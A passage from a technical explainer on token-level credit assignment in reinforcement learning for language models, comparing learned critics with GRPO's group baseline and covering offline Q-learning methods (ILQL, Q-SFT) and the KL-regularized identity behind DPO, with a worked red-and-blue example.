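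In a large group of red-and-blue responses, the average score is about 0.5. "Blue red" scores 1, so both of its tokens get an estimated advantage of about +0.5, although the first token's true advantage is −0.3.

| Estimate for "blue red" | Blue, first | Red, second |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Exact critic, λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| VinePPO, K = 9 | −0.3 ± 0.21 | +0.8 ± 0.13 |
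| Group average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations. The group average still gives the right gradient in expectation, because four out of five responses that start with blue score 0 and push the gradient the other way. It just needs more responses to estimate that gradient accurately.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.5 here, so both tokens would get +1. On a prompt where only 10% of responses succeed, the standard deviation is 0.3 and a success gets 0.9/0.3 = 3. The division therefore changes how much weight each prompt gets, but not how credit is shared among the tokens in a response. If every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

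### When a critic beats the group average

The group average can't tell a good token from a bad one in the same response, but it doesn't depend on a network that may be wrong. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, propose a simple test for choosing between the two, based on the explained variance of the critic:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V(s)) / Var(R).

At the second position in the red-and-blue example, the scores have a variance of 0.25. Subtracting an exact critic's values reduces the variance to 0.16, so that critic's EV is 0.36. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has an EV of 0, and one that swaps the values after red and blue has an EV of −1.08. Pan and colleagues prove that, at λ = 1, a critic makes the advantages less noisy than a constant baseline does if its EV is positive, and noisier if its EV is negative.

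Their method, also called EVPO, computes EV separately for each prompt's group of responses. It uses the critic if EV is above zero and the group average otherwise. They tested it with 3-billion-parameter models on two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They also tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on math.

| Success rate | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Math |
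|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks and about matched it on math. These are the best validation results from each run, on only 32 prompts per task, so small differences are unreliable. The course of training on Sokoban is more informative. EV stayed low for roughly the first 150 updates, and the policy learned faster with the group average for the first 50 updates or with 200 steps of training the critic alone beforehand.

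Venkatraman and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with the group average using Qwen3-4B, at λ = 1. The critic did better on Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, with groups of eight. It did slightly worse than the group average on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output from its input or the reverse, and trailed by more on Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn. To predict whether a half-filled Sudoku grid will lead to a correct solution, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle. A task with many turns therefore doesn't automatically favor a critic.

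The ordinary critics warmed up for only 20 updates before the policy started to change, so longer pretraining might have helped them. But the critic runs also used two more eight-GPU machines than the group-average runs, which doubled the hardware on Reasoning Gym.

The same paper also tests a mixture of the two baselines, called TETHER:

b = (1 − ρ) × (average of the other responses' scores) + ρ × V(s_t).

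The weight ρ starts at 0, and the software adjusts it after each batch to the value that best predicts the scores. TETHER computes each batch's advantages with a weight fitted on earlier batches, so a response's own score can't affect its baseline. EVPO lacks this protection because it uses the current batch's scores to choose the baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F (a set of formal math problems), tied with it on CodeIO and lost to it on Sudoku.

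### Giving the critic extra information

The critic exists only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. A privileged critic takes the partial response and extra information, such as the correct answer.

This extra information leaves the gradient unbiased at λ = 1 if, given the text so far, it is independent of the next token. Call the extra information z and the critic's output b(s, z). Its contribution to the average gradient is

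E[ b(s, z) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ] = E[ b(s, z) ] × Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = 0.

The first step uses the independence condition, and the sum is zero, as it was when subtracting V(s_t). A reference answer meets this condition, as do other responses sampled separately for the same prompt and their scores, but the rest of the current response and its score do not.

Suppose the critic for the first red-or-blue token could use that token's colour. It would output 0.8 for red and 0.2 for blue. The score minus this baseline would average zero for both colours, so the slope for the first token would be 0 instead of the correct 0.15, and the policy would never learn to start with red.

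Manvi and colleagues tested a more extreme leak by giving a critic the complete response and its score. The critic's training loss fell to zero, but its forecasts on new responses were uncorrelated with those of their best critic. Venkatraman and colleagues correctly describe the baseline's independence from the response as sufficient but not necessary, although Manvi and colleagues call it necessary. GRPO's baseline is not independent, since it includes the response's own score, but this only rescales the gradient.

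For a fixed policy, the prompt and the text so far determine the expected score, so in principle a reference answer or a set of other responses shouldn't change the true value. The extra information helps because it makes the expected score easier for a network to estimate.

Giving the critic extra information seems to help a good deal. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critics the correct answer in Reasoning Gym, the solved grid in Sudoku, and the three other responses and their scores in CodeIO. These critics did better than the ordinary critic in every setting, and better than the group average wherever it was tested. The biggest improvement over the ordinary critic was on Sudoku. Both kinds of critic used the same hardware and training settings, so the comparison between them is cleaner than the one with the group average. The experiments cover only 4-billion-parameter models, with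 two or three runs per setting, and the reported results are rewards during training.

Manvi and colleagues rely only on other responses. They generated 32 responses to each math problem with Qwen3-1.7B and trained a critic to evaluate one response given the others and their scores. To check its predictions, they sampled eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 responses. The extra context cut the error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a response, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third. More responses helped, but with diminishing returns. On their fitted curve, doubling the number of responses lowers the critic's loss by about 10%.

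They then trained the policy on 1,024 responses, with the critic fixed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, informed critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
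| PPO, informed critic, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

At λ = 0, the advantage of every token but the last comes entirely from the critic's forecasts. The ordinary critic wasn't accurate enough for this, while the informed critic produced the best results in the table. Because the advantage also includes the critic's forecast after the token, the independence condition doesn't keep the gradient unbiased, and the method works only if the critic is accurate.

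At λ = 0.99, the informed critic made almost no difference. Manvi and colleagues explain that a high λ replaces the critic's detailed signal with the observed outcome, so the critic becomes little more than a baseline. That explanation fits short responses better than long ones. Five hundred tokens before the end of a response, the outcome's weight at λ = 0.99 is only 0.007, and the estimate mostly blends changes in the critic's forecast over the next hundred or so tokens. It isn't obvious why this blending should remove the whole gain.

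The comparison with GRPO also needs some care because the 1,024 responses don't include the data used to train the critic or the other responses in its input, which Manvi and colleagues had generated beforehand. Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since fine-tuning the policy on all the correct responses in that data reached only 13.0% on AIME. But the experiment used one small model and one round of training, and nobody has yet shown that the gain lasts when the policy keeps changing and the critic has to be updated to match.

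### Treating value as a running estimate

Another way to improve the critic is to change how it represents value. If scores are 0 or 1, the value of a partial response is its probability of success, and each new token is evidence about that probability. Bayes' rule gives the update:

log-odds after the token = log-odds before + log( P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ),

where the log-odds of a probability V are log(V / (1 − V)), and both token probabilities also depend on the text so far. In the red-and-blue example, a fifth of successful responses begin with blue, and so do four fifths of failed ones. The ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The odds of success start at 1 to 1 and fall to 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.2, the correct value after blue.

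Wang and colleagues built a critic around this formula. At each position, the critic outputs a change in log-odds, and the software adds up the changes so far and converts the total to a probability. Training uses only the final score. Across seven math benchmarks, their method, TPPO, averaged 41.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 45.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 34.6% and 37.5% for PPO and 35.4% and 38.5% for GRPO. Part of the gain came from a different loss function, which also helped an ordinary critic, but by less.

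The evidence that TPPO judges individual steps better is weaker. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary critic 50.7%. During full training the gap was about 4 to 7 percentage points. They also report that the sign of the advantage, R − V, was right 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO. But if R is 0 or 1, any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gives R − V the same sign as an exact critic would, unless success or failure is already certain. TPPO's forecasts always stay in that range, while an ordinary critic can output 1.02, so some of this improvement may have little to do with judging individual steps.

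*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same update without training a critic. It computes each token's probability with and without the correct answer added to the prompt, and uses the ratio of the two as the evidence. The starting probability comes from the group's success rate. This takes one extra pass through the model per response and no extra continuations.

The ratio is only an approximation, because the second probability covers all responses, not just failed ones. For a blue first token, the ratio would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 even with perfect estimates, which gives a value of 0.29 instead of 0.2. OPPO also changes only the size of each token's advantage and, before a final normalization, forces its sign to match the whole response's. The blue token in "blue red" would therefore still get credit.

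Qwen3-4B scored 46.4% on AIME 2024 when trained with GRPO and 49.5% with OPPO, or 51.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model computed OPPO's probabilities. Removing the running estimate of success lowered the 49.5% to 46.8%, so most of that gain over GRPO depended on the estimate. Removing the sign rule lowered accuracy to 43.0%, below GRPO, so the token-level evidence was evidently not reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing which tokens to encourage.

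### Checking a critic

Explained variance is the easiest check to run, since it needs only the critic's forecasts and the scores. Developers should compute it on responses that the critic hasn't trained on, because a critic can memorize the scores of its training responses.

A critic that can't judge tokens can also easily have a high EV. Suppose half the prompts have a 95% success rate and half have 5%, and the critic gives every token in a response the same value, 0.95 or 0.05 depending on the prompt. The scores have a variance of 0.25 and the errors a variance of 0.0475, so EV is 0.81. This may be what happened in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, where EV was between 0.7 and 0.9 but the critic could barely pick the best of five next steps. Computing EV separately for each prompt, as Pan and colleagues do, keeps differences between prompts from raising it.

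A low EV isn't always a bad sign either. The exact critic in the red-and-blue example reaches only 0.36 at the second position, because the rest of the variation is luck. Its EV at the first position is 0, because it sees only the prompt there. EV also doesn't reflect constant errors, so a critic that is 0.3 too high everywhere has the same EV as an exact one. The average error at different positions is therefore also worth checking, especially if the critic started out as a reward model.

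The more direct way to check a critic is to sample continuations, as VinePPO does, and compare their average scores with the critic's predictions. Zhang argues that a critic's output is only a proxy for credit until someone has calibrated it this way or against a direct intervention. The most useful comparisons are between points in the same response or between alternative next steps, because a token-level method needs those differences.

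When the true chance of success is 0.5, estimating it from 8 continuations gives a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for 128 and 0.03 for 256. Many steps barely change the chance of success, so a small sample can easily show a change in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues used 128 continuations at each of nine points in 512 responses, or nearly 600,000 per checkpoint. They also repeated their analysis using only changes larger than one standard error. About a third of the steps with no real effect would pass that filter by chance, so even an exact critic would score below 100%.

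A smaller check can still identify a useless critic. A developer could take three points in each of 100 held-out responses and sample 64 continuations from each point. This would require 19,200 continuations and give up to 200 changes to compare, enough to distinguish a critic that is right 70% of the time from one that is guessing. Zhang recommends repeating some of the samples from identical starting points, because feeding text back into a model doesn't exactly restore its internal state and can add noise.

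## Learning Q-values for tokens from recorded text

PPO, VinePPO and GRPO all estimate how well the current policy does, so they need fresh responses from it. Q-learning instead estimates how well the best available continuation would do. This makes it suitable for offline reinforcement learning, in which training uses only a fixed dataset, such as old chat logs.

### The Bellman target

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return after adding token a to the text s, if every later token is the best possible choice. With s' for the text after adding a, the Bellman optimality equation is

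Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max_{a'} Q*(s', a').

Nothing follows the last token, so its Q* is its reward. In a conversation, s' also includes the other speaker's reply, and the right-hand side becomes an average over possible replies.

In the red-and-blue example, a red second token scores 1 whatever the first token was. The best policy therefore always picks red second, and Q* is 1 for both first tokens. The sampling policy's own Q-values are 0.8 for red and 0.2 for blue. Blue's value is lower because that policy usually follows blue with blue.

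To learn Q*, developers train a network Q_θ to make the two sides of the equation agree on the recorded tokens. The loss is the average of

( r + γ max_{a'} Q_θ̄(s', a') − Q_θ(s, a) )².

The first two terms are the Bellman target, which relies on bootstrapping. If the same parameters θ produced both the estimate and its target, every update would also move the target. Developers therefore compute the target with a slow-moving copy of the network, the target network, whose parameters θ̄ follow θ gradually:

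θ̄ ← (1 − α) θ̄ + αθ.

With α = 0.005, a typical setting, half of a change in θ reaches the copy after about 140 updates.

The loss uses the recorded text and its rewards, which can be zero everywhere except at the last token. It doesn't use propensities, the probabilities with which the sampling policy chose each token. Yang and colleagues explain that the maximum in the loss is the value of the best next token, regardless of how often the sampling policy chose it, so the loss doesn't need to correct for how often each token was sampled. The dataset must still contain enough examples of the good tokens for the network to learn their values.

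A single score at the end of a response slows learning, as it does for a critic whose targets use λ = 0. *ShiQ* points out that with a separate table entry for each partial response, the score moves back one token per update, so a 500-token response needs 500 updates before the score reaches the first token's Q-value. The paper predicts similar behavior in neural networks.

### Tokens that the dataset never shows

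The maximum in the Bellman target covers the whole vocabulary, but the dataset contains only one next token at each point in a response. The network's Q-values for nearly all the other tokens are estimates not based on observed outcomes, and the maximum tends to select one that is too high.

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each with a true value of 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.92 on average. Q-learning uses that estimate as the target for the previous token, so the previous token's estimate also becomes too high, and taking the maximum again can inflate the estimate for the token before that.

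A policy that generates new responses would eventually try the overrated token, and the lower-than-expected score would correct the estimate. A fixed dataset provides no such correction, and *VerifierQ* (2024) describes overestimation as particularly severe in language models for this reason. Offline Q-learning on text also combines off-policy data, neural-network estimates and bootstrapping, the "deadly triad" mentioned by Yang and colleagues, which can make value estimates diverge.

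### ILQL

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) proposes ILQL, a method that restricts the maximum to tokens the sampling policy might produce. Finding those tokens directly would require the policy's probabilities, so ILQL instead trains a second output, V(s), to approximate the highest Q-value among the tokens recorded after s.

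The loss for V penalizes errors unequally. With u = Q_θ̄(s, a) − V(s) for a recorded token a, it is

τu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)u² if u < 0.

At τ = 0.5, V settles at the average Q-value of the recorded tokens. As τ approaches 1, underestimating a good token costs much more than overestimating a bad one, and V rises towards the best recorded token. If a fraction f of the recorded tokens have a Q-value of 1 and the rest have 0, the loss is lowest at

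V = τf / (τf + (1 − τ)(1 − f)).

The sampling policy follows red with red 80% of the time and blue with red 20% of the time, so

| τ | V after red | V after blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.961 |

The loss for Q then uses V in place of the maximum:

( r + γV(s') − Q_θ(s, a) )².

The table therefore gives the values of the first tokens, and τ moves them from the sampling policy's own Q-values towards Q*. Q is an ordinary average over whatever follows a token, so a lucky reply from the other speaker doesn't make the token look better than it was.

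ILQL produces these values with small two-layer networks, called heads, on top of a GPT-2 small model. It has two Q heads, each with an output for every token in the vocabulary, and one V head. The target for V uses the lower of the estimates from slowly updated copies of the two Q heads, so a token gets a high estimate only if both copies give it one.

Neither loss looks at tokens outside the dataset, but generation does, because the model has to choose from the full vocabulary. Snell and colleagues therefore add a third term,

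−α log( e^{Q(s, a)} / Σ_{a'} e^{Q(s, a')} ),

where this α is a small weight, unrelated to the one for the target network. This is the usual next-token loss with Q-values in place of the model's scores. It pushes down the Q-values of tokens that didn't appear relative to the one that did.

ILQL doesn't train a new policy from these values. It takes a model fine-tuned on the recorded text, which approximates π_old, and adds β(Q − V) to each token's log-probability before renormalizing:

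π(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp( β(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ).

This β has the opposite effect from the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β moves the model further from the recorded text. V(s) is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels when the probabilities are renormalized, and only differences in Q matter.

With τ = 0.9, β = 4 and no third term, the probability of a red first token rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability of red rises from 0.2 to 0.93 after blue, and from 0.8 to nearly 1 after red. The expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

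### What the maximum adds

A simpler method would train Q to predict the recorded returns. Snell and colleagues call this single-step learning, because it evaluates the sampling policy once and then picks the tokens with the highest estimated returns under that policy. In the red-and-blue example, it would learn the values 0.8 and 0.2, and preferring red as the first token would do no harm.

If "blue red" scored 2 instead of 1, the average return after blue would be 0.4, still below red's 0.8. Single-step learning would therefore start with red and could never score more than 1, even though Q* is 2 for blue and 1 for red. Snell and colleagues give a similar example with film reviews, in which most responses that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative but the most positive ones also begin that way.

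"Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning" compares ILQL with three other methods on a dialogue task where the model asks questions about a hidden image. The model lost 1 point per turn until a separate model could identify the image from the answers. In one version, it also lost 2 points whenever the other speaker answered yes or no, which the recorded questions often prompted. ILQL scored −5.57 in that version, single-step learning −5.91, fine-tuning on only the best conversations −7.48 and ordinary fine-tuning −10.85. Without the 2-point penalty, the recorded questions were already close to optimal, and all four methods scored between −5.07 and −5.25. ILQL therefore had an advantage mainly when the recorded behavior was poor for the chosen reward.

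These experiments did not need a token-level reward model or recorded propensities. In another task, writing Reddit comments, a toxicity filter gave each complete comment one score. ILQL does need the extra model that imitates the recorded text, and training took about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning.

### Q-SFT and its ratio

The new heads in ILQL start from random weights, so what the original model learned about likely next tokens doesn't directly help them predict values. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suggest in *Q-SFT* that Q-learning has done poorly on large language models partly for this reason and partly because fitting a network to constantly changing numerical targets is unstable. Their method stores the Q-values in the model's existing next-token probabilities and trains them with a weighted form of the usual supervised loss.

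The simplest version adds a dummy token to the vocabulary. For each recorded token a, training maximizes

w log p(a | s) + (1 − w) log p(dummy | s),

where the weight w(s, a) is the token's Bellman target. The return has to lie between 0 and 1, so developers must rescale other rewards. A token that appears in a fraction π_old(a | s) of the cases contributes that fraction times w to the total weight, and the weights of all tokens, including the dummy, add up to 1. The objective is therefore highest at

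p(a | s) = w(s, a) π_old(a | s).

These probabilities are Q-values multiplied by propensities. To recover the Q-value of the next token, the Bellman target has to divide the propensity out again:

w(s, a) = r + γ max_{a'} p_θ̄(a' | s') / π_old(a' | s').

Hong and colleagues write π_β for the sampling policy, here π_old. Training on the red-and-blue data leads to these values:

| Position | Token | π_old | Target w | p | p / π_old |
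|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, after red | red | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Second, after red | blue | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, after blue | red | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second, after blue | blue | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First | blue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The dummy token gets the remaining probability, which is 0.2 after red, 0.8 after blue and 0 at the start. Both first tokens correctly get a target of 1 because the largest ratio at the next position is 1 in both cases.

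Without the division, each step back would multiply the value by another token's probability under the sampling policy. If that policy gave each token in a perfect 100-token response a probability of 0.8, the first token's target would be about 0.00000000025 instead of 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues correctly report that Q-SFT's objective contains a ratio of next-token probabilities. But this ratio serves a different purpose from PPO's importance ratio, which compares the probabilities two policies assign to the same token. In Q-SFT, p encodes a Q-value, and dividing p by π_old recovers it.

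Q-SFT first estimates π_old by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the dataset with the ordinary supervised loss. It then trains a second copy to produce p and uses a third, slowly updated copy to compute the targets. The method can therefore use conversations from an unknown source with no recorded probabilities, but its targets depend on how well the first copy estimates π_old.

### When the propensity is tiny

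In practice, Q-SFT has no dummy token. It divides the leftover weight, 1 − w, equally among the other tokens in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has N tokens, the best solution becomes

p(a | s) = w(s, a) π_old(a | s) + Σ_{a' ≠ a} π_old(a' | s) (1 − w(s, a')) / (N − 1).

The second term gives every token a little probability, even a worthless one. Dividing by π_old then gives

p(a | s) / π_old(a | s) = w(s, a) + (second term) / π_old(a | s).

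The extra amount is negligible for common tokens in a large vocabulary, but it can be large for rare ones. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and an average target of 0.5 for the recorded tokens, the second term is about 0.00001. A worthless token with an estimated propensity of one in a million then has a ratio of about 10, although no true value can exceed 1. The maximum is likely to select such a token, and its ratio then becomes the previous token's target. A target of 10 makes the leftover weight −9, so the loss falls without limit as other tokens' probabilities are pushed towards zero.

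Errors in the estimated propensities have the same effect. If one copy of the model gives a rare token a probability of 0.00001 and the other gives it 0.000001, the ratio is again 10, even though both probabilities are tiny. The published algorithm doesn't cap the ratio at 1 or take the maximum only over reasonably common tokens, though either step would help.

The red-and-blue example is an extreme case of the problem because its vocabulary has only two tokens. Under this version of the loss, p for a red second token would be 1 after either first token. The ratio, which becomes the first token's target, would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 after red and 1/0.2 = 5 after blue.

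Hong and colleagues give a theorem that bounds the learned probabilities on both sides. For every token whose Q* is at least 1/(N − 1), it states that

π_old(a | s) Q*(s, a) ≤ p(a | s) ≤ Q*(s, a).

The dummy-token version satisfies both bounds because its p equals π_old Q* exactly. The version used in practice satisfies the lower bound, but the argument for the upper bound is incomplete because it compares p with a target that contains p/π_old, and this ratio can exceed Q*.

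In a small counterexample, the vocabulary has 101 tokens and every response in the dataset starts with blue. The second token is red in 20% of responses, which score 0.5, and blue in the rest, which score 0. After the first blue, p for red is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8/100 = 0.108, and the ratio is 0.108/0.2 = 0.54. Even if the maximum considers only red and blue, the first token gets a probability of 0.54, above its Q* of 0.5. The excess is small here, but it grows as the best next token becomes rarer.

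At generation time, Q-SFT uses p itself instead of the ratio:

π(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp( β p(a | s) ).

This rule is cautious because a rare token, with its small p, gains little probability even if its value is high. With the dummy-token values from the table and β = 4, the probability of red after blue rises only from 0.2 to 0.36, and the first token stays at 50–50. The expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The rule limits the damage from overrated rare tokens when the model generates text, but it also makes the model slow to start using good tokens that the sampling policy seldom chose.

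### How Q-SFT did in tests

Most of Hong and colleagues' language experiments used GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the model loses a point for each question that isn't a correct guess. In Wordle, it loses a point for each wrong guess at a five-letter word. The chess reward is 1 for a winning move, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one.

| Method | Twenty Questions | Wordle | Chess |
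|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −17.3 | −3.81 | 0.11 |
| ILQL | −14.2 | −2.08 | 0.09 |
| Q-SFT | −13.1 | −2.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 with prompting | −13.2 | −4.96 | 0 |

Each figure is an average over 100 games, so the difference between ILQL and Q-SFT on Wordle is probably noise. For Wordle and chess, Hong and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, so only Twenty Questions tests whether Q-SFT makes better use of pretraining. In a further test on that game, with a tenth of the data and larger versions of GPT-2, Q-SFT significantly outperformed ILQL. On WebShop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.57 for an offline version of ArCHer, another value-based method.

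These results come from small, old models, so they are weak evidence of how Q-SFT would perform on a current one. They are still relevant to the claim that Q-SFT requires token-level reward models. The games gave rewards per turn or per move, and WebShop gave one at the end for how closely the purchase matched the request. Rules or a game engine could supply all of these rewards, without a network to score individual tokens. If Mukherjee and colleagues meant that implementing Q-SFT requires such a network, the original experiments are a counterexample.

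### Longer text and larger models

An earlier benchmark had given reason to doubt that Bellman targets work well on natural conversation. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) compared ILQL with Monte Carlo (MC) returns, a single-step method that trains the value heads to predict the reward still to come in the recorded conversation. They used versions of GPT-2 and rescaled the scores so that 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the maximum.

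| Task | MC returns | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Text-Nav (finding objects in a house) | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Wordle | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Unlike the other two methods, PPO could generate new games during training. ILQL did best on the mazes, where the dataset contains few successes and a good policy has to combine useful moves from different attempts. It did worse than MC returns on all three conversation tasks, even though bootstrapping should in principle let it find a better policy. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full Q-learning may be harder to scale on complex text. Hong and colleagues' Twenty Questions comparison doesn't show whether Q-SFT fixes this,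 because it didn't include MC returns.

Part of the problem may be the number of steps. A move in the maze is a couple of words, while a question in a conversation is a full sentence, so the score has to pass through many more Bellman targets to reach the beginning. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) estimates how the errors add up. If H is the number of steps and L is the average squared error in matching a one-step target, the typical error in the value at the start is about

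√(H × L).

If the typical error is 0.01 per token, the error at the first token of a 500-token response would be about 0.22, which could easily hide the difference between a good token and a bad one.

A common remedy is to add up the actual rewards over the next n steps and bootstrap only after that. This shortens the chain, but the recorded tokens in between may be worse than the ones a good policy would choose. According to the same paper, the resulting bias grows towards H times the average advantage of the recorded tokens. If the recorded tokens are on average 0.001 worse than the good policy's choices, the bias over 500 tokens approaches 0.5. More data doesn't remove it, because the errors are all in the same direction.

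Experiments on robot control and similar tasks support this account. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that one-step Q-learning struggled with long tasks whatever hyperparameters the researchers tried. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports results on the longest task in one robotics benchmark, in which a humanoid crosses a giant maze. One-step learning never succeeded, and n-step targets stopped improving at n = 4. The paper's method, which adds penalties when value estimates far apart in time contradict each other, succeeded 75.7% of the time. None of these experiments trained a language model, so they don't show how large the effect is on text.

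Another option is to treat several actions as one. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) calculates that grouping h actions can reduce the accumulated error by a factor of up to h. With text, there are far too many possible groups to take a maximum over. A 20-token sentence from a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10^94 possible versions. Snell and colleagues tried a version of ILQL that sampled whole utterances from a model and ranked them by Q-value. It scored worse than the token-level version and generated text about four times slower. *VerifierQ* still considers single tokens too small a unit for long tasks, so the best unit remains disputed.

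Some later work gets good results from learned values without building them into the model that generates the text. In *Planning without Search* (2025), GPT-4 guided by a small value function beat fine-tuned agents, including ArCHer, on a range of interactive tasks. But the fine-tuned agents used much weaker language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the value function.

Token-level Q-learning can also work well when rewards come more often. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trained small models to find paths through a graph. Models trained by Q-learning on another policy's data were about as accurate as those trained on their own, but both used process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. This is evidence that step-level rewards can help Q-learning, though finding paths is much simpler than writing text.

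Developers have mostly chosen other methods. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of offline training for code models, used policy gradients partly because Snell and colleagues had reported instability when turning Q-values into a policy. That reading is somewhat harsh, since Snell and colleagues found the instability mainly when they trained a separate policy on the values. Adding β(Q − V) at generation time was much less sensitive to the settings.

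In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that the repeated bootstrapping has discouraged people from using Q-learning on large models. They keep the Bellman equation but apply it once to the whole response, taking Q-values directly from the model's next-token scores.

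## Reading Q-values from the model's own probabilities

Next-token scores can serve as Q-values because of the KL penalty. When training penalizes a model for moving away from the reference policy, a simple formula relates the optimal policy's probabilities to its Q-values. Comparing the log-probabilities of the optimal and reference policies therefore gives an advantage for every token, without the Q heads of ILQL or the separate probability model of Q-SFT.

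### Deriving the identity

At the last token of a response, nothing follows, so the policy only has to balance the reward against the KL charge. It maximizes

Σ_a π(a) [ r(a) − β log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) ].

Now define

Z = Σ_a π_ref(a) exp( r(a)/β ) and π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z.

With these definitions, the quantity to maximize becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and the highest achievable value is β log Z.

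The same argument works for earlier tokens, going backwards through the response, with Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s') in place of the reward. At every position,

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( Q*(s, a)/β ),

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β ).

Taking logarithms of the second line gives the identity:

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

These values differ from those in ordinary Q-learning because they include future KL penalties and use a log-sum-exp instead of a maximum. The difference grows with the weight β. In the red-and-blue example, ordinary Q-learning gives a value of 1 after blue. V* after blue is 0.84 at β = 0.1 and 0.21 at β = 10, which is close to the reference policy's value of 0.2.

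At β = 1, with the original red-and-blue policy as the reference, the values are

- After red, V* = log(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.865.
- After blue, V* = log(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.295.
- At the start, V* = log(0.5e^0.865 + 0.5e^0.295) = 0.620.

The best policy picks red first with probability 0.5 × e^(0.865 − 0.620) = 0.639. It then picks red with probability 0.916 after red and 0.405 after blue. The table shows the log-ratios for all four responses.

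| Response | Score | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red red | 1 | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| red blue | 0 | 0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
| blue red | 1 | −0.325 | 0.705 | 0.380 |
| blue blue | 0 | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

Each sum is the response's score minus 0.620, the value at the start. This is true in general, because each token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in V*, and the intermediate values cancel:

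Σ_t β log( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) = R − V*(x).

The identity also holds for "red blue", which the best policy writes only about 5% of the time. It holds whichever policy produced the response, so a method based on it doesn't need propensities. The ratio in the formula resembles an importance ratio, but its denominator comes from the frozen reference model, which developers can run on any text, including a log from an unknown source.

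### What DPO learns about tokens

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Given a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, it minimizes

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ),

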